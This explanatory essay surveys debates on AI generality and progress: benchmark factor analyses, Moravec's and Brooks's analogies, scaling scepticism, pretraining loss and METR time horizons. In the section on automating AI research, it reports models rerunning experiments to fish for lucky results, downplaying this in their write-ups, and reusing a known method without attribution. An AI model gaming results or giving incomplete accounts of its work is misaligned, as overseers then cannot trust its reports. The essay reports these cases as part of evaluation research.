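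| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share captured by one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |

For comparison, the first component of human intelligence tests typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a similar figure for AI, about half, from a more varied set of benchmarks for which many missing scores had to be estimated.

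Studies also disagree about how many dimensions there are. Zhu cites a 2023 study that found three dimensions among 29 models and another study that found eight among 60. The count depends heavily on the rule for deciding when an extra dimension is real, so the size of the first dimension is more informative.

Benchmark scores correlate partly because the models being compared were released at different times. Children with bigger feet tend to read better, because they are older. Similarly, a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost everything, which produces high correlations even between unrelated abilities.

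*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* corrects for this by subtracting each benchmark's trend over time. Models ahead of the trend on one benchmark still tend to be ahead on the others, and the first component's share falls only from 90% to 77%. A similar adjustment by Zhu lowered the first factor's share of the common variation from 75% to 60%, but with so few models, the true drop could be anything from zero to about 33 points.

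Time therefore doesn't seem to explain all the agreement. But models released in the same month also differ in size and cost, and a developer with a large budget can afford to improve many separate abilities at once.

### Many towers rising at once

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at very different tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work. Developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things, so the separate abilities could improve together and look like rising water.

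Epoch AI found a small piece of evidence for the contingent world in the second component. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating software but bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics.

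The second component was only borderline significant, so this is weak evidence, as Epoch AI admits. Claude's later success in mathematics doesn't settle the matter either, because Anthropic may have improved its mathematical ability specifically, or all its abilities may have improved together.

Epoch AI thought developers' heavy spending on specialised training data was better evidence. If general improvement were enough, it would be odd to pay for practice tasks in one industry after another. But developers might also buy these tasks because practice in one industry helps in others, or because customers in that industry won't wait for general improvement.

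Shared training data could have a similar effect. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* points out that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and that laboratories optimise their models for known benchmarks. A model trained on more of this text may improve at chemistry, law and French together, but the text would do little for abilities that people rarely write about.

The difference matters for forecasts. In the deep world, AI should improve even at tasks that developers ignore. In the contingent world, developers have to pay for every gain on every benchmark. Progress could still be very broad for as long as the money lasts, but an ability that nobody pays for would not improve.

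### Tasks that nobody trained for

To tell the two worlds apart, we would want an unusual task that no developer had prepared for and on which existing models got a range of scores. If the models that were better at everything else were also better at this task, that would support the water picture. Low scores alone wouldn't be enough, because they could mean either that the water had not reached that ground or that no developer had worked on that kind of task. The first scores on ARC-AGI-3, which were near zero, have this problem.

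Zhu's study contains a partial version of this test. An average of a model's scores on the other eleven benchmarks predicted 77% of the variation on a benchmark of professional work or tool use, and a summary with several dimensions predicted 81%. These results are impressive, but Zhu held the benchmark back only from the statistical analysis, so developers could still train for it.

Haznitrama and colleagues came closer by adapting three tests that psychologists use on people:

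- In Raven's matrices, the test-taker works out which item completes a pattern.
- In a working-memory test, the test-taker searches boxes for hidden tokens without wasting moves.
- In the Wisconsin card test, the test-taker has to discover a sorting rule that changes without warning.

Across ten models, average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with average scores on standard benchmarks. This supports the claim that all abilities improve together, although the original tests are decades old and the models' training data probably included descriptions of them.

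The picture version of Raven's matrices was an exception, with a correlation of only 0.09, but with ten models the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The models' general weakness with images is a more convincing exception. On the hardest working-memory tests, several models did very badly from pictures alone, even with a full record of their earlier moves. GPT-5's score on one version rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description with no new information. People did about equally well either way. Most of these models were from 2025, and later ones may handle images better, but at that time the water was clearly lower for pictures than for text.

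Learning from experience may be another exception. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which models repeatedly play the complicated board game *Earthborne Rangers*. As of July, two months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, there was little evidence that the models learned from one game to the next.

In training experiments, researchers know what a model was trained on because they choose the data. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) trained small, old language models on nine benchmark tasks and tested them on a tenth. The models did well on the nine and much worse on the tenth, as the tower picture predicts. But training on the benchmarks themselves is an extreme case, and small models may generalise less than large ones.

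*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a more realistic experiment, in which researchers chose training documents that resembled particular benchmarks. When they targeted a set of common benchmarks, their largest models came first on those but only third on tasks outside the set. Targeting a more diverse set made the models broadly capable. So even common tests of knowledge, common sense and language understanding covered only part of what the models could learn, and a developer who trained for them could mistake gains in a few areas for the general rise that the water analogy describes. *Benchmark Shadows* (2026) uses its title as a name for such gains, which are larger on the targeted tests than in general ability.

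There is also some evidence of a shared mechanism inside the models. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) looked for internal features, or patterns of activity in the network, that seemed to help a model with new tasks after reinforcement learning. Switching these features off made the trained model worse at two tests that had not been used to find them, one of logic and one of common sense about physical objects. Strengthening them in the original model made it better at both. The questions were chosen because generalisation mattered there, so the result can't show how much the features help overall, but it is still hard to explain if every ability is a separate tower.

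The truth therefore seems to lie between the two pictures. Training often improves abilities that developers did not aim at, but the improvement is uneven and may hardly reach skills very different from the ones they trained. Nobody has yet measured how much of recent progress came from each source.

### The order in which abilities went under

Moravec's map from 1998 can now be compared with what happened.

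| Ability | Moravec's ground | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and rote memorisation | Lowlands | Computers surpassed people decades before 1998 |
| Chess | Foothills | Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Theorem proving | Foothills | A program proved a well-known conjecture in 1996, but most famous problems held out until the 2020s |
| Social interaction | High peak | Chatbots have been able to converse fluently in text since about 2022 |
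| Locomotion and hand-eye coordination | High peaks | Robots can walk and do backflips, but still struggle with much ordinary physical work |

He was right that machines would master arithmetic first and that physical skill would be among the last, but he was much less accurate about the abilities in between.

Moravec thought in 1998 that the water had already reached theorem proving. A program called EQP had run for five weeks and proved the Robbins conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. But AI began to solve famous open problems in large numbers only in 2026, about four years after chatbots began holding conversations. Social interaction involves much more than typing, but according to his map, even fluent conversation should have come well after the best mathematics.

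Vision also came earlier than the paradox suggests. Computers became much better at recognising objects around 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go, which people find far harder than recognising a cat. AI as Normal Technology notes that most of the ideas behind the vision breakthrough dated from the 1980s, but researchers needed graphics chips to make them work. The need for these chips supports Moravec's view that computing power makes the water rise, although vision's early arrival counts against his map.

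Conversation probably came early because people had written so much of it down, whereas robots still have few recordings of what hands do and feel. Conversation was some of the highest ground when programmers had to write every rule by hand, but it was much lower for models that learn from text. The height of the ground therefore depends partly on the method, and a new method can lower a peak before the water rises.

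## Aircraft, rockets and ladders: the claim that new methods are needed

Sceptics can accept that AI has become much broader and still argue that human-level intelligence needs a method nobody has invented. Brooks argued this in 2020 by comparing AI to flight. In his analogy, the researchers who started in 1956 got people into the air in balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning was the first engine light and powerful enough for an aeroplane. Reaching human-level intelligence is like reaching the moon, which requires a rocket that nobody has built.

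Brooks's aircraft analogy is more favorable to AI than Dreyfus's tree. The man in the tree gains nothing from his climb, whereas aircraft transformed war, trade and travel, and Brooks expected AI to change the world as much. He also expected the technology to improve. No modern aircraft engine works like those of 1903, and he thought deep learning would come to look just as quaint. But he was sure that even a hundred years of improvements to its basic design would not produce human-level intelligence. Papert argued from aviation that a maturing field can look stagnant to outsiders, but this doesn't answer Brooks, who didn't think AI was stagnant.

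### Why wings can't reach the moon

A wing holds an aircraft up by pushing air downwards. The lift is proportional to the density of the air and to the square of the aircraft's speed, so the aircraft has to fly faster in thinner air. A hundred kilometres up, the air is about two million times thinner than at sea level, and an aircraft would have to fly about 1,500 times as fast to carry the same weight. A light aircraft that can stay up at 30 metres a second would have to fly at 45 kilometres a second, about four times the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity. Ordinary aircraft engines would also fail at that height, because they burn their fuel with oxygen from the air. A rocket carries its own oxygen and pushes against its own exhaust, so it works in a vacuum.

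An engineer who knew this could have worked out that winged aircraft have a maximum altitude long before any got near it. The AI counterpart would be something that present methods rely on, as wings rely on air, and that runs out before they reach human-level intelligence. One candidate is human writing, which language models learn from and which is limited. Another is tasks with answers that a computer can check, which suit reinforcement learning but are rare in much ordinary work. Brooks says that present approaches might turn out to be "not even wrong", but he doesn't explain why or name either of these candidates or any other.

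Brooks's own uncertainty makes this gap more serious. We can rule out wings as a way to reach the moon because we know where the moon is and where the air ends. But he says we don't know what the technology of human-level intelligence will look like. If so, it is hard to see how he can be sure that present methods lack what is needed.

Brooks illustrates the uncertainty with gravity. If two planets have the same density, the one with twice the diameter has twice the surface gravity. On a planet twice as wide as the Earth, today's chemical rockets probably couldn't get people into orbit, and on one four times as wide, chemical rockets might never be able to. Nobody knows how big AI's planet is, which is a good reason to be unsure how hard the problem is. But Brooks considers only planets larger than the Earth, and AI's could also be small, like the moon, which the Apollo astronauts left with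 a single small engine.

Brooks is candid that he "started with the beliefs, and then found an analogy that works." He would presumably have rejected an analogy that suggested the opposite, so this one states his beliefs clearly but can't count as a reason for them. The support has to come from elsewhere, such as his decades of building robots, and a reader can't judge that experience from a story about aeroplanes.

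A commenter on the post objected instead that there may be many useful stages between today's AI and human-level AI, whereas there is only empty space between the Earth and the moon. The commenter preferred a comparison with chemistry. People once thought that making the molecules of living things required a vital force, but chemists then learned to make more and more complicated ones.

Wings and rockets can also be combined. In 1963 the X-15, an American aircraft with wings and a rocket engine, climbed above 100 kilometres after a bomber had carried it up and released it. Its engineers added the new method to the old one. OpenAI did something similar when it added large-scale reinforcement learning to language models. Someone who says AI needs a new method could mean a replacement for the present ones or an addition to them, and an addition is usually much quicker to try.

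### The ladder of generality

Brooks briefly mentions an older version of his story, in which people build longer and longer ladders to reach the moon. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) instead use a ladder to summarize the history of computing. Each rung is a method that reduces the work people have to do to get a computer to perform a new task.

| Rung | What people have to do for a new task |
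|---|---|
| Special-purpose hardware | Build a new machine |
| Programmable computers | Set up the same machine differently |
| Stored-program computers | Load a new program |
| Machine learning | Collect examples and choose which features matter |
| Deep learning | Collect a large number of examples |
| Pretrained models | Adapt an existing model with fewer examples |
| Instruction-tuned models | Describe the task in words |

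Height on this ladder represents generality. Unlike Dreyfus's climber, who has to come down before he can make real progress, a climber on the ladder keeps using the rungs below. For example, chatbots are deep-learning models that run on stored-program computers. Each step up is therefore real progress towards generality, even though each one required a new invention.

The climber can't see how many rungs are left. In 2015, deep learning could easily have looked like the top one. We can now give computers instructions in plain English, but there could still be one more rung or ten. The rungs are also unevenly spaced, and people usually recognise one only after they have stood on it for a while.

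Narayanan and Kapoor warn against assuming that a few more rungs on the ladder will bring AGI, which would need no adapting to new tasks. They point out that the effort of adapting AI has fallen much less for important work where errors have serious consequences. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but over more than two decades, because developers can't let cars crash as they learn.

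They also suspect that researchers have become too conformist to find the next rung quickly. A reader commenting on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, quotes their complaint that the transformer has dominated for most of a decade "despite its well-known limitations". They aren't sure that the growth in AI papers, whose number doubles in less than two years, amounts to progress.

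Part of the argument is about products. In slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates invention (a language model), innovation (a code editor built on it) and diffusion (people learning to use it), and notes a "big gap between models and products". A review in Jotwell, a journal that recommends legal scholarship, takes the ladder to be mainly about the slow work of building and adopting products. On that reading, the ladder is a good argument about how soon AI will change the economy but a weak one about general intelligence, because how general a chatbot is doesn't depend on how many law firms use it.

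*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes another objection. In an interview, Narayanan described a foreseeable future in which chief executives could hand most of a company's big decisions to AI. The post argues that an AI able to do this would have to think and generalise much as people do. If so, Narayanan and Kapoor, who proposed the ladder, expect something close to general intelligence and disagree with other forecasters mainly about its effects.

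There may also be a new rung already. Seventeen months after Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay, GPT-6 Astra finished the ARC-AGI-3 games, in which nobody describes the task. The games are simple, so it is too early to say that AI no longer needs instructions for work in general, but the step from the last rung was fairly quick.

### What scaling is supposed to lack

The survey that sceptics cite most often is by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), which asked researchers whether scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 76% of the 475 respondents chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely", and that 67% of respondents were from universities and 19% from companies.

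The question covered all current approaches, though people often summarise the result as a vote against language models. It also didn't cover timing, so a researcher who expected a new method to produce AGI within five years and one who expected it to take a century would both have answered "unlikely". The survey dates from early 2025 or before, when reasoning models were only a few months old, and it isn't obvious whether respondents counted the reinforcement learning behind them as a current approach or a new one.

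The report that came with the survey is more specific about what is missing. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists long-term planning, continual learning, a structured memory of past events, causal reasoning and interaction with the physical world.

Several well-known researchers have since left large companies to work on such gaps. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes three of their approaches. It also quotes LeCun as saying, before he left Meta, that "just scaling LLMs" will not produce human-level AI.

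LeCun thinks that language models lack a good model of the world. A language model predicts the next word, and a video model may predict every pixel. His alternative, called JEPA, compresses its input into an abstract summary and predicts how the summary will change, so it can leave out details such as the exact position of every leaf. He wants to combine this with a system that acts and learns from the consequences. A robot using one version of JEPA moved unfamiliar objects on command.

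David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, objects to models learning from people at all. He raised over $1 billion for a company that aims to repeat AlphaZero's success outside games, with models that learn entirely from their own experience. Yuan Cao, formerly of DeepMind, thinks language models can only recombine what they have stored and need an explicit network of concepts that can change as they work.

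Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is less committed to a particular remedy. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said that AI was returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". His main complaint was that models generalise much worse than people.

Driving illustrates that complaint. Transformer's writer learned to drive in about 50 hours, which at 30 miles an hour is 1,500 miles. Waymo's cars have covered more than 200 million real miles, over 100,000 times as many. But the comparison overstates how quickly the writer learned, because it leaves out the sixteen years they had already spent learning to see, move and judge distances. Alexander argued similarly in the debate on the AI Futures Project's blog that a learner facing its thousandth task can draw on the previous 999.

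The evidence on world models is mixed. In 2022 researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They found that the network had formed a representation of the board and used it to choose moves. Other researchers trained models to predict driving directions in New York. The directions were almost perfect, but the map they implied was full of impossible streets. So predicting sequences can produce a world model, though good predictions don't guarantee an accurate one.

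Two of the supposed gaps have narrowed since the sceptics described them. The mathematics of 2026 makes it hard to maintain that language models can't have new ideas, though Cao could reply that those proofs mostly recombine known concepts and that he meant inventions like the concept of number. Models have also got better at learning from practice. In July there was little evidence that they improved at *Earthborne Rangers* from one game to the next, but Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first to improve substantially over ten games. A new employee, however, has to keep learning for years, far longer than ten games take.

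The companies that scale the most aren't sure scaling is enough either. Hassabis estimated a roughly 50% chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing.

### Alexander's list of breakthroughs

Even if Hassabis's ideas are missing, they may come soon. Alexander argues this in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* using Lindy estimates. These depend on how big the missing idea has to be, so it helps to apply them to his whole list of past advances. His rule is that *a* years after an advance, the chance of another as big within the next *t* years is *t*/(*a* + *t*). That chance reaches 25% after *a*/3 years and 50% after *a* years.

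| Advance | Date | 25% chance of another as big | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 1950s | about 23 years | about 70 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 1967 | 20 years | 59 years |
| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 5 years | 16 years |
| Transformer and large language models | 2017 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Chatbots trained on human ratings | 2022 | 16 months | 4 years |
| Models that reason before answering | 2024 | 8 months | 2 years |

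Alexander treats the list like an evolutionary tree and asks which ancestor AGI will share with today's chatbots. LeCun thinks the first AGI may well use deep learning, but not large language models, so on his view the missing idea is about as big as the transformer. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, which may require an idea as big as deep learning.

The list is Alexander's own, and other people would choose differently. It includes two advances from the past four years but leaves out backpropagation, the method networks use to learn from their errors, which researchers popularised in 1986. Recent advances often look bigger than they will later, so the last two rows deserve little weight, and his main estimates don't use them.

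History is a weak test of the rule because the rule's predictions are so spread out. In 1977, ten years after the multi-layer perceptron, the rule would have given a 50% chance of another advance as big by 1987. The next one on Alexander's list came in 2010. But the rule would also have given a 23% chance of no such advance before 2010, so the long wait doesn't refute it.

A more serious problem is that AGI might need two ideas, as Hassabis allows. Suppose that breakthroughs arrive at a steady rate, and that before looking at the record we thought every rate equally likely. This assumption leads to Alexander's formula, and it also implies that the chance of at least two breakthroughs within *t* years is

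(*t* / (*a* + *t*))².

For ideas as big as the transformer, *a* is 9. If two such ideas are missing instead of one, the 25% date moves from three years away to nine, and the 50% date from nine years to about 22. The second idea therefore more than doubles the wait, but there is still a substantial chance of finding both within a decade.

Alexander's rule also covers only the discovery. He expects development to be quick, partly because laboratories already have plenty of unused proposals. If scaling stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion while they tried these out, and then progress would continue from where it left off.

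However, some good ideas may be hard to recognise in a small trial. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a network design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run but four times as efficient in one 100,000 times larger. A laboratory that tested the design only in a small run might discard it.

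A new method may also need data that nobody has collected. The head of one company that builds world models compares today's to GPT-2, the much smaller predecessor of GPT-3. To improve them, start-ups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry, because the internet has far less of this footage than text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found that data can matter more than methods. They trained small models with each year's public methods and each year's public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the same is true of large models, a laboratory with a brilliant new method could still spend years gathering the data it needs.

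Alexander's best precedent is reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of capability, driven by these models. Progress did not visibly pause when the new method took over. But OpenAI could add it to existing language models, as engineers put a rocket engine on the X-15. A replacement for language models would have to catch up with them first, so this precedent is weaker evidence about LeCun's proposal than about the kind of addition Hassabis may have in mind.

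### Whether AI could find the missing method

Estimates based on past breakthroughs assume that people will keep making the discoveries. If AI could make them, the wait might be much shorter. Epoch AI tested this in October 2026 by asking models to match a training method that human researchers had recently published. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe the experiment:

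1. The human method, called SDPO, trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen it.
2. Each model got 3,000 hours of time on graphics chips, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access.
3. Each had to think of an idea, program it, run the experiments and write up the result.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% if we generously ignore how much its method slowed training. It seems to have done this by copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments so that luck would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that these reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up.

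Epoch AI then tried two newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model tested by rebuilding part of SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original SDPO, so the models had trouble implementing ideas as well as coming up with them.

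SDPO is a useful refinement, much smaller than anything on Alexander's list. If AI can't yet find a refinement like this, it seems unlikely to find an advance as important as the transformer by itself. But the comparison is a little unfair to the models. Epoch AI chose a human method that was already known to work, though most human ideas fail too, and it didn't give a human team the same 3,000 hours. The comparison also covers only one task.

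The failure seems odd, given that similar models have proved famous theorems. Part of the reason may be that ideas are easier to check in mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof conclusively, and usually with little computation. Testing a training method requires training a model, and the result is noisy. An AI that has thousands of bad ideas for each good one can therefore try them all in mathematics but not in AI research.

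Public records of other discoveries fit this explanation fairly well. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, finds clear acceleration in mathematics and in the discovery of security flaws. It finds none in seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient, including work on the chess program Stockfish and on training a small language model. However, laboratories keep many of their improvements secret, and the analysis dates from August.

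AI does much more of the routine research in the laboratories. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol carried out the later stages of Luna's training from a fairly vague prompt. Anthropic said in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, which leaves the shifts to people.

How much this help has sped up progress is in dispute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI labour has roughly doubled the pace of research, though he thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it later. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's progress also doubled in speed in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to help much, while Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up only once, so Anthropic's acceleration may simply be due to reasoning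 training, which it adopted later. If that is right, AI has sped up research less than Davidson thinks, and people are still finding the important methods.

### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published data on whether pretraining, its oldest method, was still improving. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, before any reinforcement learning. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives probability *p* to the word or piece of a word that comes next, the loss for that piece is −log *p*, and researchers average this over the whole text. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

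Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this number is central to progress because most other techniques only harness the intelligence that prediction produces. He published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code.

METR fitted two straight lines to the 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

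This is surprising because increases in computing power usually bring diminishing reductions in loss. In a typical scaling law, the part of the loss that training can remove is proportional to *C*^(−α), where *C* is computing power. If α is 0.05, each tenfold increase in computing power removes about 11% of what is left, so each reduction is smaller than the last. A sudden acceleration needs a much bigger increase in computing power, or better methods.

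The earlier part of the curve is just as relevant to the scaling dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index.

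Someone who saw only the loss in 2025 could reasonably have concluded that pretraining had reached its ceiling, as Dreyfus concluded about chess programs in 1972. Pretraining then improved faster than ever. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) takes the data as confirmation that there was no plateau. On this measure there plainly was something like one for almost three years, but the data show that it was not permanent.

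They don't show what ended it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that METR should have considered a mundane explanation. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated human research at once and use the computing power that had become available in the meantime. On this account, the line is steep because OpenAI is clearing a backlog, and it should flatten again. An acceleration caused by AI research would be more likely to continue. The steep part of the curve covers less than a year, which is too short to distinguish the two explanations.

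The measurement also has problems. OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the comparison. General capability indexes show no matching break. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use longer answers.

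If current methods are like an aircraft that can climb only while there is air, pretraining loss is still the closest thing AI has to a measure of how much air is left. The loss has a floor above zero because some of what people write is unpredictable, and a model at the floor would have nothing more to learn from predicting text. OpenAI's models evidently hadn't reached it in 2025, when progress looked flat. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss leaves out everything a model learns in reinforcement learning. A model could therefore keep gaining ability after its loss stopped falling, and nobody knows whether a model that reached the floor would have human-level intelligence.

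## False summits and long roads: how much distance is left

A method can have no ceiling and still have a long way to go. Two analogies illustrate how AI may be on the right path even if that path is much longer than it looks. In one, a walker reaches what she took for the summit and sees a higher one behind it. In the other, a fast vehicle is on a very long road.

### The false summit

In 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single neural network trained on 604 tasks. Gato could play Atari games, caption images, chat and control a real robot, and learning one task didn't erase another. Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind, wrote on Twitter, "It's all about scale now! The game is over!" In *Scaling False Peaks*, Henney (2022) replied that Gato was at best "a false summit on the right path" and at worst a local maximum, the top of a hill in the wrong range.

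A walker on a false summit can carry on climbing, but one on a local maximum has to go back down first. Henney leaned towards the second possibility, because growth often requires a new form of organisation. A small business can run on spreadsheets, but nobody could run Amazon on bigger spreadsheets.

Henney also drew evidence from history. Early researchers had underestimated how hard machine translation and vision would be. In the 1960s, Minsky and Papert gave undergraduates a summer project to connect a camera to a computer and have it identify objects, a problem that took the field decades.

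De Freitas was premature, since Gato was mediocre at many of its tasks and researchers have needed much more than scale to make progress since. The gentler of Henney's two descriptions has held up better. Today's leading models also use transformers and learn many kinds of task in one network, so Gato's design was probably a step in a useful direction.

The false-summit analogy is little help in forecasting. A walker on a false summit learns that the mountain is higher than she thought, but the true summit could be ten metres above her or a thousand.

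### The long road

In *The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 post on his blog Second Thoughts, the programmer Steve Newman argues that people keep underestimating the distance left because they can see the full size of some problems only after solving part of them. Engineers don't find out about windblown rubbish until their car can stay in its lane, and the car doesn't drive enough miles to meet many fire crews until it can deal with rubbish. Newman knew of nobody who had expected people to confuse driverless cars by putting traffic cones on them, and one car drove into wet concrete. The cars still weren't ready for general use sixteen years after a promising contest in 2007.

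Newman thinks the same thing happens with intelligence. People assumed a computer would have to think to play chess, until programs played well without doing anything like it. They assumed a biology exam required a lot of reasoning, until GPT-4 passed one with shallow reasoning and a huge store of knowledge. This is a fair defence of sceptics accused of changing their standards, because a success can show that a task was a worse test of intelligence than people thought. However, a sceptic who uses this defence after every success can never be proved wrong.

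In the essay, Newman measured the time to AGI in "decades", not "years", though he had not yet settled on an estimate. Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward*, from late 2024, compares AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific. Optimists notice the boat's speed, and pessimists claim it has slowed down. Newman thinks both overlook the width of the ocean.

He also imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold at downhill skiing, then at gymnastics, swimming and climbing. It seems about to win everything, until someone notices that it has never faced an opponent directly or played with teammates. It follows prepared plans and can't react to other competitors. The untried sports stand for work that nobody was giving to AI in 2024, such as managing a room of eight-year-olds or sorting out a struggling team.

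One reader objected that these examples mostly showed a lack of access, and that an AI with cameras in the classroom or with the team's emails might do quite well. This is a good objection to the examples, but it doesn't affect Newman's main point, because nobody could know how AI would do at this work until someone tried using it.

AI has since attempted some of the untried sports. In 2023 Newman noted two limits on the tasks AI had succeeded at: a new employee could have done them without knowing anything about the company, and a qualified person could have done them in a few minutes without revising anything. The second limit has largely gone, since models now complete programming tasks that take people a day, but the first is still serious. Self-driving cars have also become a less discouraging example, because Waymo's now carry passengers every day, though only in areas the company has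 chosen.

"Decades" is therefore an old estimate, and Newman has since emphasized his uncertainty more. In 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, he was highly uncertain about when AI would overtake people at reasoning about unfamiliar problems. He still suspected that some improvements, such as those in continual learning, were like climbing a ladder to get closer to the moon.

### Why a score is not a distance

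A forecaster needs a measure of distance to work out how much of the road is left. Benchmark scores may not provide one, even though a model that goes from 40% to 60% seems to have covered a fifth of the way. Critics call this the y-axis problem, after the vertical axis on charts of scores over time.

Suppose tasks come in seven equally spaced levels of difficulty, and a model can do every task up to its own level. The model gains exactly one level a year. Two testers each write a test of 100 tasks. From the easiest level to the hardest, Test A has 5, 5, 10, 40, 30, 5 and 5 tasks, and Test B has 5, 5, 5, 5, 10, 40 and 30.

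| Year | Model's level | Score on Test A | Score on Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 20% | 15% |
| 2 | 4 | 60% | 20% |
| 3 | 5 | 90% | 30% |
| 4 | 6 | 95% | 70% |

The model improved by the same amount every year, and only the number of tasks at each level differed. Yet Test A alone would suggest that progress had almost stopped in year 4, and Test B alone would suggest that it had suddenly sped up. Both tests still put the four versions in the right order, so a score is much better evidence of which model is ahead than of how far ahead it is.

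The top of the scale is also not the goal. A model that scored 100% on either test would be at level 7, and a real job might need level 12. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem by defining 100% on their scale as AGI, but the points on that scale may still be unequal steps.

Real tests are also biased toward tasks that current models fail, because a test that every model passes can't tell them apart. A new benchmark therefore starts with low scores however good AI already is, as the ARC tests did, and gives developers a target. Scores then climb steeply on one benchmark after another, and they would do so whether the road ahead was short or long. Averaging many benchmarks doesn't necessarily help, because testers in the same year tend to choose tasks just beyond the same models. Few of them write tasks that no model can even attempt, so Newman's team sports don't appear on the charts.

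### METR's time horizon

A measure is easier to interpret if its units mean something outside the test. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed using the time that people need. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates it:

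1. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it uses estimates instead.
2. The model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.
4. The horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

If *h* is the horizon and *t* is the time a person needs, the curve has the form

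chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 1. It then has a 67% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one. It reaches 80% reliability only on tasks of half an hour or less.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, and the model itself usually finishes several times faster than a person. The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, so the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

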